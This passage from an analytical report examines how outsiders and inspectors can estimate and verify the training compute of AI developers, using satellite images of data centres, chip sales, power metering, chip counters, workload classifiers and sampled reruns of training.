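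Permits and company statements provide a cross-check. Diesel generators pollute, so a builder normally needs an air permit, and the application often includes blueprints and the number of generators. For Abilene, the analysts had six values for one building's power, including cooling, that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW). Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The analysts settled on 147 MW. They assume by default that such a facility needs 1.4 times its IT power at peak, which leaves 105 MW for IT. In October 2026 they lowered the IT figure to 103 MW, after Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings provided 618 MW.

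To convert power to chips, the analysts divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. At Abilene this comes to about 2 kilowatts (kW) for Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips:

103 MW ÷ 2.04 kW ≈ 50,400 chips per building

Each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so the eight buildings together reach:

8 × 50,400 × 5 × 10^15 ≈ 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s

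That is as much as about a million H100s.

Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times 103 MW, but Crusoe had already reported the 103 MW figure, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The earlier estimate of 105 MW, only 2% higher, is a somewhat better test. Buildings 7 and 8 are less certain. The entry counts them as running from 1 November 2026, although Oracle gave no date and the latest satellite image is from July. The analysts assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3. A quarter of the compute listed for Abilene depends on this assumption.

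### Errors at each stage

The table gives the main errors that Epoch AI reports or that its revisions reveal.

| Stage | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| Finding sites | The database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval: 30–79%) |
| Cooling equipment to power | Up to a factor of 2 either way on paper; within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time |
| Power to chips | Nearly a factor of 2 in one case where analysts had assumed the wrong chips |
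| Chips to peak FLOP/s | Small for a known chip; a factor of 2 if someone misreads the data sheet |
| Peak capacity to actual use | Average power draw is typically 60–80% of capacity |

The cooling model has done well where the analysts could check it. They counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on a Google building in Omaha, and the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW. At sites with other reference figures, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But the analysts had tuned the model using some of the same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites.

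It can also fail badly when someone misidentifies the equipment. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single building can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

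The type of chip at a site can affect a compute estimate more than the site's power does. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a revision on 6 November 2026 cut the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW. The analysts had assumed that the site held only Huawei's Ascend 910C, and now thought it held a mixture that included many slower chips. Counting the cooling units more carefully would not have corrected the assumption about the chips.

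Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, is a harder test because outsiders published an estimate before the company gave exact figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers there in August 2025 and inferred about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later reported about 110,000 of these chips and 210 MW in a stock-market filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

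By June 2026 the site had grown about fourfold. The 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists for that month matches the server power in the filing plus a standard 14% for other equipment. The cooling calculation alone gave about 850 MW, which is about a tenth lower, a small error for this kind of work. But because the published estimate now follows the company's numbers, comparing the two would no longer check the accuracy of either.

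### Announcements that images contradicted

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, uses two case studies to compare what companies announced or had permission to do with what was visible from above. Its author had also helped label satellite images for Epoch AI's database, so the report is not an outside review of that work.

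The first is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility, and an image from the day before confirms this. Khazna said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

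FAS considers the April statement optimistic or strategically timed, but allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even with a photograph of a building site as evidence, the disagreement here too may be about definitions, though the missed start date is clearer.

The second case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. In 2024 xAI was expected to receive permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July officials approved 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12. The number of turbines is weak evidence of compute, but the case shows that an outside count can expose a breach of a specific limit when that limit applies to something visible.

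In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's researchers saw only about 350 MW of cooling at the site. The researchers estimate that the site came close to a gigawatt of IT power about five months after the announcement.

All these companies had reasons to exaggerate. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold would have the opposite incentive, and none of these cases tests whether images can expose a company that understates its capacity.

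### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Outside estimates are most valuable where companies disclose little. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the compute of one of China's largest AI sites. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the north zone have little cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings there probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate.

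Four buildings remained, with cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone, to get about 216 MW. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with 170 MW between them. One image shows water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" around the fans show that they were turning when the satellite took the picture.

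No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

They consider the result plausible because it would account for about 11% of all the 910Cs sold. This check would rule out an absurdly high figure but is otherwise weak, because the same sales estimates determined which chips they assumed were in the buildings.

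The comparison with Abilene shows why the type of chip matters. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Abilene about 1,240. An analyst who got Horinger's power right but assumed it used Nvidia's current chips would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

### What thermal images add

Ordinary photographs show a data centre's construction better than its operation. Once the building is finished, its exterior changes little, and parked cars show only that staff have come to work. Thermal cameras can show whether the equipment is giving off heat.

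SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that the company's satellite images, at 3.5-metre resolution, can show which cooling units and substations are under load. They could reveal a site's start-up days or weeks before its owner announced it. SatVu sells these images and gives no error rate. It launched its second satellite only in March 2026, according to FAS, which treats thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

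SynMax, another company that sells monitoring data, flew drones with thermal cameras over Abilene and found that the cooling equipment of the first two buildings was hot. It cites a start date of 31 July 2025 for both. Epoch AI dates full operation to late September for the first building and 24 December for the second. Some of this difference probably comes from different definitions, since a building's first chips can be running months before the last ones arrive.

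A thermal image could correct an estimate that assumed an idle building was full. It is much less useful for identifying the work inside. The bitcoin mine in Texas that SatVu uses as an example appears as a warm roof, and so would a hall of chips training a model.

### Chip sales as a limit on the total

Analysts can also start from chip sales, because few companies design advanced AI chips and the listed ones report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales takes Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing, which was $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. It uses the company's comments to investors to divide this revenue among types of chip, then divides each share by an estimated price to get the number of chips.

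Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* added chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

All the training runs in the world have to fit within this total, much as all land-use emissions have to fit the growth of CO2 in the air. But chip sales are a looser constraint, because the total is itself an estimate. It is also far too large to help with a single run. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, 15 million of them could perform in a year:

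15,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP

That is enough for 1,900 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. One percent of these chips could finish one such run in about 19 days, and nobody knows average chip prices precisely enough to notice if 1% of the chips were missing.

The ceiling is more useful for a country with a limited chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in a year, and concludes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Horinger's roughly 1.5 kW per chip, a gigawatt would take about 660,000 chips, or four fifths of that year's shipments. An analyst who saw such a building would therefore have good reason to doubt that it was full.

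### Public estimates of a single model

Outsiders can estimate computing capacity from data centres and chip sales, but developers declare the compute used to train a particular model. To estimate training compute, outsiders mostly use the same two formulas as the developers. For downloadable models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, they also rely on the developers' inputs, so they can check little more than the arithmetic.

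Analysts estimate training compute for the largest closed models from leaks, executives' remarks or comparisons with similar models. The usual figure for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, depends on details that OpenAI never confirmed. Analysts sometimes infer compute from a model's test scores, but this becomes less reliable as developers learn to get better results from the same compute.

Site data can at least limit the possibilities. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* has roughly 100,000 H100s at the first Memphis site from 2 September 2024 until 17 February 2025, around the time xAI released its Grok 3 model. If all of them had worked on one model at 16 bits and 40% utilisation for those 168 days, the total would be:

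100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 14,500,000 s ≈ 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP

A declaration of 2 × 10^27 for a run at that site would be hard to believe, but one of 5 × 10^25 could be true, because the chips may have spent most of the time on other work. The calculation also assumes that xAI used no other site.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of how much compute each leading developer uses for research, training and serving users. These company-wide estimates avoid the problem of multiple sites, but even an accurate total would not show how a developer had divided its training compute among models.

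### Hours to reach a threshold

The calculation for Grok 3 gives such a loose limit because large sites now do so much computing in so little time. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus used about 139 MW of IT power, or 1.4 kW each. A one-gigawatt site of the same design would hold some 700,000. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days:

10^26 ÷ (700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 360,000 seconds

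They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about ten hours. The table compares this invented site with two real ones, using Epoch AI's August 2026 figures for Colossus 2 and its estimate for Horinger. All the times assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Site | IT power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented site with H100s | 1,000 MW | 10 hours | 4 days |
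| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 6 hours | 2.6 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 3.6 days | 36 days |

Training at 8 bits, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use, could roughly halve the times for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, so the shortest possible time to reach a fixed threshold has halved at the same rate.

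Satellite operators might photograph a site in high resolution every few weeks or months. Between two images of Colossus 2, its owner could complete several runs above the threshold or none, and the images would look the same. They could show that the site was capable of training the model, but that is nearly always true of a large site.

Images also can't distinguish training from serving users, since the same chips can do both. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI assumes the switch took place by 1 June. An image from 15 June shows no major change to the site since February, though the work inside had presumably changed completely. Analysts knew about the new user only because the companies announced it. Colossus 2 has three known users, and images can't show how they share it.

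Better estimates of capacity would do little to solve this. Even if the estimate for Colossus 2 were exact, an analyst would need records or measurements from inside the data centre to know what the chips had done during a given six hours.

### Small, dispersed and hidden sites

An undeclared training run could take place at a known site, alongside other work, or at a site that outsiders haven't found. The 46% coverage figure doesn't measure how well outsiders can find AI data centres, because the team gives priority to large sites and mostly covers those that opened in 2024 or later.

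Coverage has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites and about 15% of world compute, a year before the 46% estimate. It argues that the massive chillers at large sites are hard to hide. This seems right for a gigawatt campus, which takes a year or more to build and needs a visible connection to the grid.

But a threshold run can fit in a data centre much smaller than a gigawatt campus. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, about 13,000 current Nvidia chips could perform 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, using around 26 MW of IT power. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need a tenth of the chips and power. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and that together these could hold a significant amount of compute. Smaller data centres can also occupy ordinary commercial buildings, without the features that make a large campus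 recognisable.

FAS doubts that even large sites can be found from images alone, because many of the buildings look too generic. The successful searches partly support this. Epoch AI's analysts found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by looking for familiar designs, but they already knew from a newspaper which county to search. A government with its own satellites and intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

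A developer could also spread one run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Twenty such groups of H100s would need only about 7 MW each, and at 40% utilisation they would together reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If slow connections between the sites halved utilisation, the run would take 58 days, which is still feasible.

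The incentive to hide a training run by dispersing its chips depends on the rules. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres unless an international agreement prohibits such runs, which would give a cheating government a reason to disperse its chips. The EU only requires developers to notify it and meet further duties, so they have much less reason to spread a run across twenty buildings. A developer who wanted to avoid those duties could more easily use a known data centre and not notify the EU.

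Where states might try to evade an agreement, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on detecting secret data centres. The supply chain has few points to watch, and chips are closer than buildings to what the rules are meant to control. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips that report their own location could eventually replace some of these visits, but they would first need better protection against tampering.

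## Measuring a training run from inside the data centre

A verifier with the legal right to enter a large data centre could meter its electricity, read the chips' activity counters, copy network traffic or rerun parts of the training. These methods could reveal more than satellite images, which can't show what the chips did during a particular six hours. Most of the methods don't involve reading the developer's code or model weights. Rerunning training requires both, so designers propose doing it in a sealed environment that releases only the result.

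### Estimating FLOP from electricity

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's electricity use should indicate how much arithmetic it has done. In 2026 a researcher tested this on a workstation with two Nvidia V100s, a type of chip that developers used for frontier training several generations ago.

The researcher trained small language models on random text in 88 configurations, which varied in size, shape and the amount of text processed at once, and ran each one ten times. Software that counts operations from the sizes of the matrices supplied the true totals. The estimator used three signals: the chips' power draw, how often their memory was active, and how much data they exchanged. In its simplest form it was:

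FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory − energy for data exchange − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher calibrated the energy figures on a random two thirds of the configurations, tested the estimator on the rest, and repeated this with 200 different splits.

| Estimator | Median error on the held-out workloads |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power only | 12.9% |
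| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The formula worked better with power alone than with all three signals, which is encouraging because a power meter is much easier to install than a tap on the links between chips. Even the weakest result is well within the 30% margin that the EU guidelines allow developers. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, its median error rose to about 25%.

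A frontier cluster would be much harder to measure. Abilene has about 400,000 chips of a far newer type, and the networks connecting them also use energy. The V100 runs all used 16-bit arithmetic, while most frontier runs probably now use 8 bits. The power readings came from sensors on the chips' own boards, through software that a real data centre's operator would control. A verifier would have to calibrate the estimator by running known training jobs on the developer's hardware. An earlier version of the experiment, on a single small computer board, had an average error of 4.5%, so the problem may get harder as the hardware grows.

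Even a perfect estimate of compute from electricity use could be up to a third higher than an honest declaration, because it would include the repeated work that the EU guidelines let developers leave out.

### What a power meter cannot rule out

A dishonest operator poses a different problem, because the energy used by an operation isn't fixed. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and they can't be determined from power readings alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work even a perfect meter could not rule out.

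Take an invented job of 10^25 declared operations, each of which could cost between 1.0 and 1.2 units of energy. The verifier has to accept any total up to 1.2 × 10^25 units. If the job really ran at the lower cost, the operator could spend the difference on other work at 1.0 unit per operation:

(1.2 − 1.0) × 10^25 ÷ 1.0 = 2 × 10^24 hidden operations

The full calculation also includes uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and limits hidden work to the chip time that declared work leaves unused.

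Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work could equal at most 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This limit assumes that every unknown takes the value most favourable to hiding work, a combination that may be impossible in practice, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's declared-format capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

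Even a fraction of 0.059 could allow a lot of hidden work at a large site. If the same fraction applied to Colossus 2, hidden work could reach 10^25 FLOP in under two days and 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. Power metering alone therefore seems better suited to exposing a grossly understated total than to showing that a site has done no undeclared training above a threshold.

### Utilisation from the chips' own counters

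Outside analysts usually have to guess utilisation, but an operator can measure it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nvidia uses on its own clusters and that needs no information about the model. The method multiplies the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are busy by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. The result is close to the U in the hardware formula, because matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training.

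Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the utilisation that training software had reported for 608 jobs. The two had a correlation of 0.78, but for one job on 288 chips the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%. The software had used the wrong FLOP formula for an unusual type of model. A developer who relied on it for a declaration would have unintentionally overstated the job's compute by a factor of two.

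In the same work, reported utilisation in training averaged about 20% over two weeks across a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters, whereas outside analysts often assume around 40%. An analyst who applied that assumption to those clusters would have estimated about twice the true compute. A carefully managed frontier run may well achieve higher utilisation than these clusters did on average.

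Nvidia built this method to find wasted capacity. A verifier can't simply trust counters that the operator's software reads out, and Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant ways of reading them don't exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements for situations where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it, but these give statistical signs of activity rather than a total of the compute used.

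### Telling training from other work

Compute totals based on power or utilisation include all the work on the chips, so in 2026 several teams tried to use physical readings to distinguish training from other work.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It misclassified about 3% of other work as training. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy was 43–87%.

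The operator's software supplies those readings too. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five seconds of recording, they could separate training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models they had not used to fit the classifier. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip adjusts the model's parameters, a step that is limited by memory speed and has no equivalent in inference. Disguising the training slowed it by 28–69%. The most effective disguise cut detection to 48–88%, but an added rule raised it to at least 98%.

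Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach on the same type of chip. The verifier first records the current while the chip does its declared work, then flags any later current that departs from the recording. The method needs no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

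The method depends on the first recording. If the inspectors leave out one kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever that work runs, which at least reveals the mistake. But if training takes place during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept it and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording and later test the monitor with work they know is training. An alarm would show that the work differed from the declaration, but wouldn't prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation.

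One meter for a whole building would be far more practical than installing a probe on each of 400,000 chips. In a large training run, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, they detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

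*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more pessimistic, and finds that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, has no distinctive power signature from outside. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the paper mainly considers how much power a site draws, while the simulations consider how the draw rises and falls over time. But nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre with many chips, and other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false detections.

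Reliable classification would help check a declared total by setting an upper limit on the chip-hours that could have gone into training. It wouldn't show which model the chips were training, so a developer with several models could still assign too little of the time to one of them.

### Rerunning samples of the run

Recomputation checks a particular model's training directly. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version for scientific work, in which the "developer" is a researcher who wants others to trust a result:

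1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves the state of the model at the start, the weights at the end and a list of the data used in between.
2. The developer computes hashes of these files and publishes a summary hash. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer is now committed to the record.
3. The verifier draws some segments at random. The draw uses information that didn't exist when the developer made the commitment, so the developer couldn't have known which segments to prepare.
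4. The verifier reruns those segments and compares the results with the recorded ones. An exact match isn't necessary. The test is how large the mismatch is relative to how much the segment changed the weights.

The verifier can rerun a small sample because the chance of missing widespread cheating falls quickly. If 5% of 10,000 segments are false and each rerun would expose a false one, the chance that 60 random checks find at least one is:

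1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Those checks repeat only 0.6% of the training, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a run of 10^25. They would almost certainly miss a single false segment, but one segment in 10,000 hardly affects the total.

This work could be adapted to verify a FLOP declaration, though none of it is designed for that. The verifier could count the operations in each rerun segment and scale the count up to the whole run. The segments should also form an unbroken chain from random starting weights to the released model. If a developer left out the second half of a run, the chain would stop before reaching that model. Rerunning the training would not reveal compute used outside the chain, such as compute used to generate non-public training data, which the EU counts.

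A dishonest developer might also invent a training history for the model that shows less compute than was actually used. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open research problem.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record of every update to the weights, with occasional replays. The record stores compact fingerprints of the weights, which reduces the need for full copies. With this method, training a model with 2 billion parameters took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A frontier developer would probably resist a 19% slowdown, but the tests don't show whether the overhead would be the same for a frontier model.

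*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that replaying checkpoints gives only statistical assurance. A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. But Liu and Sharma consider these proofs usually too slow for training. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 40,000 times as many parameters.

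### Network taps and cloud operators' records

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. This would make it harder to move a secretly trained model out of the building, but wouldn't directly prevent the training. The traffic that distinguishes training comes from chips sharing their adjustments to the model's parameters, and it stays on the internal network.

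Taps on the data centre's internal network could in principle count the updates in a training run. If the verifier also knew how many tokens the model processed per update, multiplying the two would give the total number of training tokens, D in the model formula. Tapping the network is difficult because internal links carry far more traffic than external ones, and even small delays slow the training.

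Cloud operators may already have a simpler second account of a training run. At Abilene, Oracle presumably knows how many chips OpenAI had and for how long (N and L in the hardware formula). If Oracle also kept the chips' counter readings, it could supply the utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari mention earlier proposals for cloud companies to act as record keepers and verifiers. They also note that a customer who rents chips doesn't control the underlying system, so the readings are harder to falsify than those from a developer's own hardware.

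These records would still be only partly independent, because the operator has a commercial interest in keeping its customer. If a developer used several cloud providers, someone would have to add up their records. A developer that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, has no separate operator that could supply records.

### Six layers and how ready they are

The table lists six largely independent verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose for checking declared uses of computing power and finding undeclared ones. They based the list on existing research and 18 interviews with experts.

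| Layer | What it could provide | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A comparison of traffic between chips with the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips; the taps and the analysis need development |
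| Physical sensors, combined with reruns | A check that declared jobs are real and add up to the site's total | Would fit existing chips; needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to implement, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and with precedents, but of unclear effectiveness |
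| National intelligence | Information from people, networks and signals | Has precedents and may need no cooperation, but of unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but they give no dates. The 2026 experiments have started to address some of the problems they listed, mostly using one or two chips or simulated data.

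Power metering and recomputation both belong to the layer of physical sensors, and they work best together. A verifier would rerun samples to check the declared jobs, add up the compute those jobs needed, and compare the sum with the total for the whole site estimated from the sensors. The drop from 1.16 to 0.059 in the power study depended partly on combining the two methods.

The three layers that rely on people could also help to establish intent. An engineer who had seen the true total could report that a developer knowingly declared half of it, whereas power meter readings would be the same if the developer had made an honest mistake.

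### Two designs for rival states

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, proposes a different system from Scher and Thiergart's, though both works were written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about agreements between hostile governments.

Scher and Thiergart would have each data centre keep a register of its chips' work. Verifiers would check the entries, partly by rerunning declared jobs, until too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a large training run. The reruns would take place in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that classifying work by its power use would hold up against a well-resourced state. They consider restricting the connections between groups of chips more promising. Each group could still serve users, but the groups couldn't train a model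 together efficiently, so the restriction would prevent a large run rather than measure one.

Cankaya's working draft describes a check that doesn't require chips both sides trust. Taps on the network would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the developer kept the data. When the verifier picked a sample, the developer would supply the original data to an isolated room inside its own facility. Each side's computers would rerun the work there, and no result would leave until they agreed.

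The two also differ on timing. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of approaches to need years of research, though they think developers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can build from existing parts and deploy in weeks or months. That timeline is a goal for a system still being designed, so Scher and Thiergart's estimate seems safer to plan around.

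Cankaya also argues that verifying a model's total FLOP would not be enough for such an agreement, because a verifier could infer little from the total about how the developer trained the model or what people use it for. This argument is persuasive for a treaty that restricts dangerous uses. A regulator that only wants to know whether a declared total is roughly right could manage with much less information, perhaps a cloud operator's chip-hours, the utilisation counters and a few rerun segments.

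Any of these checks can fail for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance how they will investigate a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but the checks would deter little if the developer could blame every mismatch on a fault.

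## Comparing a declared run with an independent estimate, step by step

The developer in this comparison is hypothetical, and applying the land-use steps to it is our inference. Only the figures for real companies come from published sources.

The developer has a campus with 150,000 chips of the H100's class. An analyst watches the site for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and assumes 40% utilisation:

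150,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 s × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP

For the same 90 days, the developer declares one training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is almost six times as large, but it covers everything the chips did. To compare the two, the analyst needs an account that balances:

site compute = declared runs + other training + experiments + inference + non-AI work + sold capacity

### How AI companies divide their compute

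Companies rarely publish such a breakdown, so the evidence comes mostly from press reports and stock-market filings. For 2024, Epoch AI uses reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute spread over several years. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

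Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the training runs behind released models at three companies and compared it with each company's R&D compute spending. These runs made up a minority of that spending, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

| Company and period | Inference, share of compute spending | Final runs, share of R&D compute spending | Source |
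|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26–31%, depending on how one counts research | 9.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | No figure | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third | No figure | Downing |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | No figure | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | No figure | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |

The shares for final runs are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

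Sold capacity can be a very large item. Epoch AI cites a statement by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google's cloud business in 2025. But that half also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, so an analyst who entered all of it as sold capacity would wrongly include a lot of Gemini inference. Meta uses perhaps half of its AI compute to recommend posts and advertisements, which is AI work but has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that between 33% and 80% is left for Meta's frontier lab.

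All the shares in the table are shares of spending, which is a poor guide to FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually use chips less fully than final runs do, so the same money buys fewer FLOP. The price of compute also varies. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

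Applying the published shares to the invented site gives an odd result. If half the compute went to R&D, and between 9.6% and 22.6% of that went to final runs, the site would have spent this much on them:

4.7 × 10^26 × 0.5 × 0.096 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

4.7 × 10^26 × 0.5 × 0.226 ≈ 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer declared 8 × 10^25. That figure first looked like a sixfold understatement and now looks like an exaggeration, but neither conclusion is reliable, because the shares are averages over a year and a whole company. A developer could easily devote much of its best campus to one run for three months while its researchers experiment elsewhere. An analyst can use the averages to decide what to ask about, but needs records from this site for these 90 days to complete the account.

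### Sorting the developer's ledger

Suppose the developer provides those records as a ledger with the account's six categories. Before adjusting anything, the analyst sorts the entries into common classes, as Melo and colleagues do with land-use data.

Two other entries belong with the declared model. After the main run, the developer trained the same model further with reinforcement learning and listed that compute under other training. It also used an older model to write training text for the new one and listed that compute under inference. The table gives the account in units of 10^25 FLOP.

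| Item | Developer's ledger | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Main run (declared) | 8 | 8 |
| Later training of the same model | in other training | 2.5 |
| Synthetic data for the same model | in inference | 1 |
| Other training | 5.5 | 3 |
| Experiments | 6 | 6 |
| Inference | 21 | 20 |
| Non-AI work | 1 | 1 |
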